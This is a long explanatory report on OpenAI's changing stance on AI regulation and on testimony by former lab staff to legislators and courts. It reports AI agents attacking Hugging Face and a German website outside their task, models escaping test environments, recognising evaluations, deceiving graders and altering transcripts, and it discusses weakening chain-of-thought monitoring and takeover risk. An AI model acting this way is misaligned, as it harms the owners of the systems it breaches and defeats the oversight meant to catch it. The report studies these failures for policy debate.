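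OpenAI has moved closer to Brundage's position for now. It said it would resume the training it paused in September only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). This reverses the burden of proof that worried him, because training stays paused until there is evidence of safety, but OpenAI still decides how much evidence is enough.

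## Did OpenAI back the regulation its chief executive asked for?

OpenAI decides for itself when a model is safe enough to train or release. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress to give the government part of that power. Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed a California bill that contained much of what he had asked for. Two former employees accused him of dropping his support for regulation as soon as it became a real possibility.

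### What Altman asked the Senate for

Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023 (transcript in Hendrix, 2023, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day", Altman named three.

He first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards, including "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Finally, he would require audits by independent experts, "not just from the company or the agency".

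He was just as clear with Senator Lindsey Graham, who asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence. "We've been calling for this," Altman said. When Graham suggested that losing its licence could put a company out of business, Altman agreed that an agency should have that power.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that a licensing agency was necessary for models closer to AGI, but not for those of 2023. He was also more cautious in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), which said the government "should consider" a mixture of "licensing or registration requirements". A government can refuse a licence, whereas registration may only require a company to report what it is building. Altman also asked for testing inside and outside the company before release, and for companies to publish the results.

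### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, went through California's legislature in 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. The protocol would have had to describe how the company would test for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Critical harms included mass-casualty attacks with biological or nuclear weapons.

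The final text of *SB 1047* would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed such a risk and required a yearly independent audit from January 1, 2026. The newsletter writer Zvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and that if a violation led to harm, the fine would have been 10% of what the company had spent on computing power to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations.

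| What Altman asked for in 2023 | What SB 1047 would have required | Match |
|---|---|---|
| An agency that licenses powerful models and can withdraw the licence | No licence; enforcement by California's Attorney General, and a new state board | Weak |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before release | A written testing procedure, and no release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Strong, but developers would have written their own tests |
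| Independent audits | A yearly audit by an outside auditor | Strong |
| Published test results | A published safety protocol, with an unredacted copy for the Attorney General | Partial |

SB 1047 was usually milder than Altman's proposals where the two differed. He wanted companies to need permission before releasing a powerful model, while the bill would have let them make their own judgement and answer to the Attorney General afterwards. OpenAI did not complain that "unreasonable risk" was vague and that companies would not know what it meant until a court ruled, though that would have been a fair objection.

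### OpenAI's letter and the former employees' answer

OpenAI (2024) announced its opposition in an August 21 letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon, by then its chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported the aim of developing AI safely but that the federal government should regulate the most capable models.

Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security, and that the federal agencies dealing with them have far more expertise than a state. If California hired its own specialists, he said, it would compete with those agencies for a small number of qualified people. He also said a "patchwork of state laws" would slow American companies down while they competed with China. He warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and cited members of Congress from the state who opposed it.

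William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to California's governor and legislative leaders. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly", so they were "disappointed but not surprised" by its opposition. They said that Altman had once promised OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", but that he opposed it now that "actual regulation is on the table".

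They also answered Kwon's arguments. Companies could not escape the bill by leaving California, they said, because it would apply to anyone who did business there. OpenAI had already promised the White House most of what the bill required, so the bill would mainly let the state enforce those promises. They thought enforcement was necessary because OpenAI had broken its own rules before. In their account, GPT-4 had reached users in India too early, "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures".

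Saunders and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI months before it sent its letter, so they couldn't report how the company reached its decision. Kokotajlo did tell Fortune that he had earlier seen OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff gain more influence over what its researchers could publish, as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reported. But most of their own letter is an argument from public documents, so readers can check it without trusting either man.

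OpenAI responded that it strongly disagreed with how the two had characterised its position. On substance, it still relied on the argument in Kwon's letter that it wanted regulation, but at the federal level. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision of his bill, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies overseeing risks from weapons but did not argue that any of the tests, reports or audits would be unworkable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

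### Can a company want federal rules and oppose a state bill?

OpenAI's defence is sound in principle. Altman asked the US Senate for a national agency and international standards, and he never asked the states to act. A company that has to follow fifty sets of rules may spend a lot of money without making anyone safer.

The defence excuses OpenAI in 2024 only if the company was supporting a federal bill that would do a similar job. Kwon named three bills. By his account, one gave the US AI Safety Institute Congress's backing, another widened access to resources for AI research, and the third paid for education and training. He didn't mention a licence, a compulsory test or a compulsory audit in any of them. The federal measures he praised for reducing risk relied largely on voluntary commitments, which Altman had told the Senate were not enough when he called government intervention "critical".

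The former employees also wrote that Congress was unwilling to pass meaningful AI rules, and that it could override California's law if it ever changed its mind. So SB 1047 would have provided rules in the meantime without preventing the national system OpenAI said it wanted.

OpenAI later adopted this view. In September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged states to pass similar safety laws that Congress could eventually turn into a national law. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called this "reverse federalism". If state laws can lead to a federal law in 2026, it is hard to see why a state law would have obstructed one in 2024.

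### Altman's second appearance and the turn to growth

OpenAI moved further from Altman's original proposals in 2025. In March, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that the leading AI companies had stopped "begging for regulation" and now talked about growth and beating China. Lehane told Axios it was time to accelerate AI policy for the new administration.

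Altman returned to the Senate that May to testify before the Commerce Committee. He said that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Two years earlier, he had told Graham that OpenAI had been calling for a licence that companies must hold before release, which is a form of government approval.

This contradiction is more serious than the one over SB 1047, because Altman was discussing federal rules on both occasions, so the argument about states doesn't apply. He might reply that he had wanted licences only for models close to AGI, and that a general approval system would cover much weaker ones. But models had become considerably more capable since 2023, so by his own reasoning the case for licensing should have grown stronger.

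### Brockman's donation

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". By October 2026 the group was spending millions of dollars on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Two candidates it helped said on their campaign websites that they opposed "heavy-handed" AI regulation.

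OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money personally. The distinction matters because executives are entitled to political views that their company doesn't share. But it is less reassuring here because Brockman is OpenAI's president and the group, Leading the Future, focuses mainly on how the government should treat his industry. He wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and Leading the Future says it wants a "strong, responsible" national framework.

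Charlie Blaettler, who works for a rival political group, accused some industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" while funding campaigns against candidates who support it. He has an interest in saying so, but the conflict he describes is real, because the members of Congress whom those campaigns help elect will vote on any rules that OpenAI requests.

The New York Times reported in September that the Brockmans had backed out of giving a second $25 million. If so, their position may have moved in the same direction as the company's. Reuters also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had given at least $40 million to a group that takes the opposing side on state laws, so it is also trying to influence who writes the rules.

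### OpenAI asks for binding rules

The company's official position changed during 2026. In a policy agenda published on June 3, OpenAI (2026) supported safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and asked Congress to have a federal agency test the most capable models. It wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks in return for a comprehensive federal system.

On September 9, after the Hugging Face attack, Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called for compulsory national rules on testing, independent assessment, security and incident reporting. He also endorsed four Californian bills, including SB 813, which sets up a process for approving independent organisations that can assess AI risks.

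NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal and reported that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four bills. Lehane conceded only that "some of these bills we did not endorse in the past". He said OpenAI had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what its models could do.

OpenAI gave up little by endorsing SB 813. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that California's legislature had already passed the bill and that Newsom signed it the same day. As Lehane described it, the bill also requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have. It creates a supply of approved assessors, whereas SB 1047 would have made every large developer hire an auditor each year.

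OpenAI went further on September 15, when Lehane backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits of the largest AI companies. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that the company had never supported such a requirement at the federal level. Altman had asked the Senate to require independent audits three years and four months earlier.

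The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections.

Lehane's explanation fits part of what Altman said in 2023, when he tied licensing to the approach of AGI. But laws take time to pass and more time to come into force. SB 1047's audits would have begun in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

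The audits might not have prevented the attack. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky uses exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the attack began during an evaluation. Its reporting rule might have made more difference. OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring of 2026, and company officials knew about it for weeks without telling the public, according to The Business Times. If the takeover had counted as a safety incident under SB 1047, OpenAI would have had to report it within three days.

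### Does the charge of inconsistency still hold?

Saunders and Kokotajlo were right in August 2024. OpenAI opposed a bill milder than the proposals of its own chief executive, Sam Altman, and the federal bills it offered as alternatives contained none of his three requests. Altman's remarks in 2025 strengthened their case.

Their charge is only partly true of OpenAI's position in late 2026. The company now supports compulsory testing and independent audits, and it wants the states to act until Congress does. Jolyen reports in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* that on November 4 Lehane also called for ways to shut down dangerous AI systems. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a way to do this. But Lehane didn't ask for a licensing agency in his September statement, so OpenAI has not returned to Altman's most demanding proposal.

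A company may also support regulation for reasons other than caution. NDTV reported that critics close to the White House think the large AI companies want rules that will protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to the few companies building the most capable models, which would exempt most smaller competitors.

OpenAI's position on the FRONTIER Act is a better test of its sincerity than its statements are. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill to cover more safety incidents and to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. OpenAI has asked Congress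 to override state laws on the same risks, with no exception for stricter ones. To support Trahan's version, it would have to accept both national rules and stricter state rules, which it refused to do in 2024.

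## What did former staff tell legislators and courts?

Trahan and other lawmakers have to write rules for companies whose work they cannot see. Since 2024, legislators in Washington and New York have questioned former staff to find out more, and a federal jury in California has heard from some of them.

Witnesses at a hearing or trial answer other people's questions, so they may have to concede something they could have left out of a resignation post. Their answers also enter an official record, which later questioners can quote back at the company.

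A witness who testifies under oath also risks prosecution for perjury, a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years. A separate law covers some unsworn false statements to Congress. Perjury requires saying something one doesn't believe, so a witness who sincerely predicts a catastrophe that never comes has not committed it. An oath is therefore a much stronger reason to trust what witnesses say they saw than what they predict.

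A subpoena, a legal order to appear, makes it harder to accuse a witness of seeking publicity and can help people still bound by confidentiality.

| Proceeding | Former insiders who gave evidence | Under oath? | Under subpoena? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, September 17, 2024 | William Saunders, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, David Evan Harris | Yes, all four | Apparently not; senators thanked them for coming forward |
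| *Musk v. OpenAI*, federal court in Oakland, April and May 2026 | Rosie Campbell, Natasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and others | Yes, like all trial witnesses | Unclear |
| Senate subcommittee on disaster management, September 30, 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Unclear | Unclear |
| New York City Council, October 5, 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo, Alex Turner | Unclear for these three; company representatives took an oath | Kokotajlo and Turner yes, Coxon no |

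### Saunders and Toner at the Senate in 2024

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years before he resigned. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he credited the company with pioneering parts of the testing for dangerous capabilities. But he said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", and he feared it would miss an important danger in a future model. He gave no examples in the statement, so this charge is harder to check than the later accounts of particular launches.

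Saunders was much more specific about security, saying that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not claim that anyone had done so. Theft matters for keeping AI under control because a thief can remove a model's safeguards. Saunders had worked with these systems himself, and his account could be checked against OpenAI's access records from those years.

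Saunders also told the senators that "no one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled". He expected training by human feedback to fail for more capable systems, because they might manipulate their supervisors or hide their misbehaviour until after release. He said the Superalignment team, which was looking for an alternative, "had to figure it out as we went along". He knew first-hand how the team worked. His claim about the whole field goes beyond that experience, but OpenAI had admitted much the same when it set up the team.

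Saunders also made forecasts in his statement. He thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, by September 2027, and he doubted that OpenAI would be ready. He based this partly on o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. According to him, OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. Saunders had left seven months before the announcement, so he had no inside knowledge of how the company had tested o1.

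Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she argued that even companies trying to do the right thing have strong reasons to hurry. They need billions of dollars from investors, compete for a small number of researchers, and have no agreed measure of how much safety testing is enough. In some companies, she wrote, the launch date therefore determines how much safety work gets done. She asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches the same way.

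She also wrote that serving on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked what she had in mind. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), she named the deployment safety board, which was meant to coordinate safety between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the safety board's approval.

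Saunders and Kokotajlo had cited the same release a month earlier as evidence that OpenAI broke its own safety rules. In Toner's account, Microsoft went ahead with the release, and OpenAI's safeguard failed to stop a partner that was planning an important launch. The difference matters because a company can discipline its own staff more easily than its largest investor. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, but she told the senators only what journalists had already reported.

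Her second example was the hurried launch of GPT-4o, which she said OpenAI had scheduled for the day before a Google event. She had left the board six months before that launch and was passing on concerns that others had raised.

Hawley read Toner an assurance that Altman had given the same subcommittee and asked whether it was accurate. Altman had said that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tests it extensively, brings in outside experts and puts strong monitoring in place. Toner replied that it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", but that the real issue was how much is enough and who decides.

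Toner's answer helps OpenAI, because a critic with good access to the company told the Senate under oath that Altman's description could be accurate. It also explains how leaders and departing staff can describe the same company so differently. OpenAI can truthfully say that it tests every model, even if a safety team receives the model a couple of weeks before launch and has to do what it can in that time. Toner gave this as an example from the industry in general and said she wasn't referring to any incident at OpenAI.

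Hawley also raised Toner's earlier public claim that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Toner said one of the processes she had in mind was the deployment safety board. But her duty of confidentiality limited what she could say, and she did not tell him what Altman had said to the directors, so this exchange is not enough to prove the claim.

When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, Toner said it depended on how fast the company's research advanced. She would have "serious concerns" if its most aggressive predictions came true, and would be somewhat less worried if they did not. She said throughout that she didn't know how soon AI would surpass people or how hard it would be to control.

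The other two witnesses had worked elsewhere. David Evan Harris said that the two teams he had worked on at Facebook and Meta, election integrity and responsible AI, no longer existed. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, said that internal incentives pushed developers to launch quickly. Their evidence supports Toner's point that commercial pressure affects the whole industry, but neither had worked on the problem of losing control of advanced AI.

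### Safety staff in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

Twelve former OpenAI employees, including Saunders, Kokotajlo, Adler and Hilton, submitted a brief in the case in April 2025. They argued that the nonprofit had to keep control of the company because OpenAI had used that structure to persuade staff and the public that its mission would come before profit. A brief of this kind gives the judge legal argument from people outside the lawsuit, not sworn evidence.

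Todor Markov, another of the twelve, also supplied a declaration, a written statement signed under penalty of perjury. He accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known of the non-disparagement agreements. Markov had to infer what Altman had known, though he could swear to what Altman had told the staff. Markov was working for Anthropic, a competitor, by the time he made the declaration.

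The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. AI safety was never its main subject, and Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported that the two sides argued over how much of the testimony should deal with it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that Musk was building his own AI company despite the risks he described.

Of the former safety employees who gave evidence, Rosie Campbell spoke most directly about how OpenAI had changed. She joined in 2021 and worked on Brundage's AGI readiness team. "When I joined, it was very research-focused," she testified, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said it became more like a product-focused organisation over time.

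In late 2024 OpenAI told Campbell that it was dissolving her team. Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, reported that staff could look for other jobs inside the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do. She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that work. She also worried that the directors who joined the board after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced.

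Campbell saw the company change and lost her own team, so her evidence on both is first-hand. Her view that OpenAI could not easily fulfil its mission afterwards is a forecast. The company could reply, as it did when it dissolved the Superalignment team, that other teams had taken over the work.

On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell how the company could have paid for its research without selling products. She acknowledged that it probably needed a lot of money. But when they asked about the enormous computing power that AI requires, she said that commercial products needed it and that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This was her weakest answer, because Leike's team had complained of too little compute, and a company that cannot afford chips cannot give them to its safety researchers. Her position makes more sense if OpenAI could have pursued its mission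 without building the most capable models itself.

The jury also watched recorded testimony, given under oath before the trial, from Natasha McCauley, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She described resistance to oversight and repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. She knew first-hand that the board distrusted him, but she was less well placed to describe the "toxic culture" below board level, which the directors had heard about from others.

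Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Another witness, David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said that no board should accept such conduct. His testimony doesn't show that Altman did it, because he had no firsthand knowledge and was giving his opinion of what the allegation would mean if it were true.

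Sutskever also testified. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used evidence from Sutskever, Murati and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Molo, in his closing argument, reminded the jury that Altman had not given an unqualified yes when asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

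One of OpenAI's witnesses, its "chief futurist", told the court that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety. *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) describes him as one of several witnesses who disputed that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments.

The nine-member jury did not have to choose between these accounts because it found on May 18, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had waited too long to sue. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. PBS reported in *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit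 against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that Musk promised to appeal.

OpenAI therefore won the case without a finding that it had taken enough care. Campbell's evidence remains on the record, with no finding for or against it.

### Kokotajlo on misalignment that nobody notices

Kokotajlo testified on September 30, 2026, before a different Senate subcommittee, on disaster management, which Hawley was chairing. He had left OpenAI more than two years earlier and was running the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. His job at OpenAI had included forecasting, and most of his testimony was about what he expected to happen.

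In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and they were starting to train it to do the rest of the research. He guessed they had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. If they did, people would be like the directors of a company staffed entirely by AI systems, and would depend on those systems to explain what was going on.

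He feared that developers would not notice if such systems were misaligned. His main example was the Hugging Face attack, which the agents carried out even though they knew it fell outside their task. He said they had "apparently" earned reasonable scores on alignment tests.

Kokotajlo gave three reasons why misalignment would become harder to detect:

- Models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test may say little about how they will behave elsewhere.
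- Developers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that it writes out. He said this was becoming less reliable.
- AI systems are becoming better than people at hacking, and some have already tried to deceive grading systems or alter the transcripts of what they did. A misaligned model might destroy the evidence.

An invented example shows how much the first problem could matter. If one model in five is misaligned and a test catches 90% of those with no false alarms, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being misaligned. If models learn to recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 10% of the misaligned ones, a model that passes still has an 18% chance of being misaligned, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

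The Hugging Face attack only partly supports this argument. If Kokotajlo is right about the scores, the alignment tests failed to predict what the agents would do. But the agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability, so they did not always behave well when tested. His claim that tests will "soon provide almost no evidence" is a forecast, and developers may find tests that models cannot recognise.

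He called alignment research "more like psychology than engineering" because researchers don't design a model's behaviour piece by piece. In his view, this makes AI companies unusually likely to believe they have solved a problem when they have only covered it with "duct tape that will fall off later".

Kokotajlo asked the senators for far more openness from the companies. He complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue agents and had given it six days on site. He also asked that companies use less of their compute to automate AI research. Recent estimates suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half their compute for AI research and development, and he proposed reducing that to perhaps 10%. Some of the difference could go to safety research and some to useful products.

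The second proposal would also provide a way to check the leaders' words. Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had all agreed that companies should pace the development of the most capable models. Kokotajlo said that if they meant it, measured progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic would start to slow.

### The New York City Council hearing

Five days later Kokotajlo repeated much of this to the New York City Council. The council had subpoenaed him and Alex Turner, the former Google DeepMind researcher, and both gave evidence by video. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, appeared voluntarily and in person.

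The council rarely compels anyone to appear. It issued no subpoena even when the police department repeatedly missed oversight hearings in 2023, according to City & State's *Julie Menin* (2026). Julie Menin, the council's speaker, wanted evidence for a package of AI bills, and all 51 members could take part.

In his most useful evidence, Coxon said that AI now wrote most of the code at the leading companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". He described his work towards the end of his time at Anthropic as an attempt to "automate" himself. Mistakes in this code could be especially serious because the companies use their software to train and monitor the next models. A misaligned model might also put flaws in the code on purpose.

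Anthropic has confirmed the first half of the claim, writing in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The second half is based on what Coxon saw at work, but an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, has described something similar, which gives it some support. Kokotajlo had quoted him in his Senate testimony as writing that he "barely" looked at raw code anymore and struggled to engage deeply with the model's explanations.

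Neither man's remark shows how much code is deployed without a proper check. Developers also rely on automated tests, and a second AI model can review the first one's work, although that review helps less if both models have the same flaw. The companies could settle the question by publishing what share of changes a person reviewed and how many serious errors the reviewers missed.

Coxon also told the council, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet." Training and safeguards clearly change what models do, so the statement is too strong if it means that developers have no influence over them. It's easier to defend as a claim that nobody can guarantee a model will stay within its limits, and the attack on Hugging Face made that hard to dispute.

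Coxon thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" on the current path, and said that this could end in human extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Both had worked inside the companies, but their estimates are still judgements. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Coxon called for a slowdown in the development of the most capable models, and thought that the "kill switch" the council was considering might help only in the short term.

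Turner's first-hand evidence was about his failed attempt to add limits to Google's Pentagon contract. When Menin asked how to balance safety against competition with China, Turner said that misaligned AI was also an adversary, and that the companies were "racing to build and grow" it at home (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own*, 2026).

Kokotajlo said again that developers were already poor at noticing misalignment and would soon be much worse. He told the council that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", apparently without the qualification he had used in the Senate. He added that OpenAI had taken days to find out what the agents were doing, which matches the company's timeline.

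### What the companies told the council

Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified under oath at the same hearing. Meta had agreed early on to attend. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the other three accepted only after Menin's office warned that it might subpoena them. Musk's AI company received a subpoena but did not attend. It wrote that it wanted to work with the city, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. The city took legal action.

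Three of the four representatives worked on policy. Only Anthropic's Logan Graham led a technical team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The choice of witnesses mattered because people can testify under oath only to what they know. When council members asked about the safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, said she had played no part in the decision and didn't know whether sharing information was the reason. She did say that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, but that doesn't show whether the company followed them.

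Before the hearing, OpenAI had written to the council that it tested models for dangerous capabilities and "concerning behavior", strengthened its security and watched for failures of its safeguards. Meta said safety was "core to everything we do". Graham welcomed "smart regulation" and said getting AI wrong would have real consequences. Alice Friend, who works on AI policy at Google, supported a comprehensive federal framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told the council they supported checks by outside evaluators.

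Little of this contradicts the former staff. Kokotajlo said that the agents had passed their tests and then misbehaved. He never said that OpenAI didn't test its models, so the company can't answer him by confirming that it runs tests.

Menin also asked about an interview published the day before, in which Altman said "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Dwyer answered that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit from the technology. She and Altman may both accept small harms and reject catastrophes, but that leaves open how large a chance of catastrophe the company would tolerate.

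Menin had asked all four companies to quantify the risk in the worst case. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Dwyer replied, "I don't know". She added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the companies could put a number on the risk.

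Dwyer had good grounds for refusing to guess, since the council would have learned very little from a made-up figure given under oath. But industry leaders had offered estimates elsewhere. Toner's 2024 written statement quotes Amodei putting the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Even 10% would be far too high by Dwyer's standard.

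She also told the council that OpenAI should not train models unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control, a rule that may be more useful than a percentage. Saunders had told the Senate two years earlier that nobody knew how to ensure this for AGI, and Coxon had just told the council that nobody knew how to ensure it for any system. OpenAI could answer them by publishing its case for each new model before training begins and letting outside evaluators look for flaws in it.

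## Do researchers leaving Anthropic and Google say the same?

Researchers leaving Anthropic and Google make complaints that overlap with those from OpenAI but differ in kind. People who left OpenAI mostly argue that the company did not keep its pledges. At Anthropic, senior staff and their best-known critic agree that AI could kill everyone but disagree about whether a company that believes this should keep building AI. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over whether a company's published principles still bind it when a powerful customer wants something else.

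### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and led its safeguards research team. He left on February 9, 2026, and posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X the same day, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*.

Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation, where staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He named no specific failure, such as a skipped test, a model released too early or a broken promise. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". He warned that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises" that went well beyond AI. Gizmodo found that his footnote on these crises led to a book of philosophy.

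As head of a safety team, Sharma was well placed to notice pressure on safety work, so his letter is reasonable evidence that the pressure existed. It is much weaker evidence of how Anthropic responded, because staff who resisted the pressure could have written the same thing as staff who gave in to it.

Outsiders saw Anthropic's values tested a few weeks later. The Pentagon demanded that the company drop the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance from its contract. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, Fortune (2026) reported. The company's values did govern its actions here, at considerable cost. But a dispute about weapons is little evidence of how Anthropic decides when a model is ready.

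### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months there. The headline of *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, implies that he had worked at Anthropic for three years, but he had spent most of that time at OpenAI.

"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it and raced anyway. In Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which published the whole thread in Turkish, he calls this an arrogant gamble that nobody should start from a private company's Slack, the messaging service its staff use.

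Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that he found its efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a slowdown across the industry. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarised the interview, reports that he thought events could be out of control by the end of 2027.

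The day after he resigned, he told a reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or leave out some of its oversight.

This is compatible with his charge that Anthropic was not acting responsibly if he regards the race itself as irresponsible, as he seems to. A company could follow every step of its safety procedure and still be reckless to build superintelligence at all. So his resignation is not evidence that Anthropic broke its own rules. It isn't strong evidence that the company kept them either, because he was there for only four months and did not work on a safety team.

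Anthropic did have failures that summer. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Coxon saw the danger in such incidents. They show that Anthropic failed to contain some of its tests, but not that it rushed those tests to beat a rival.

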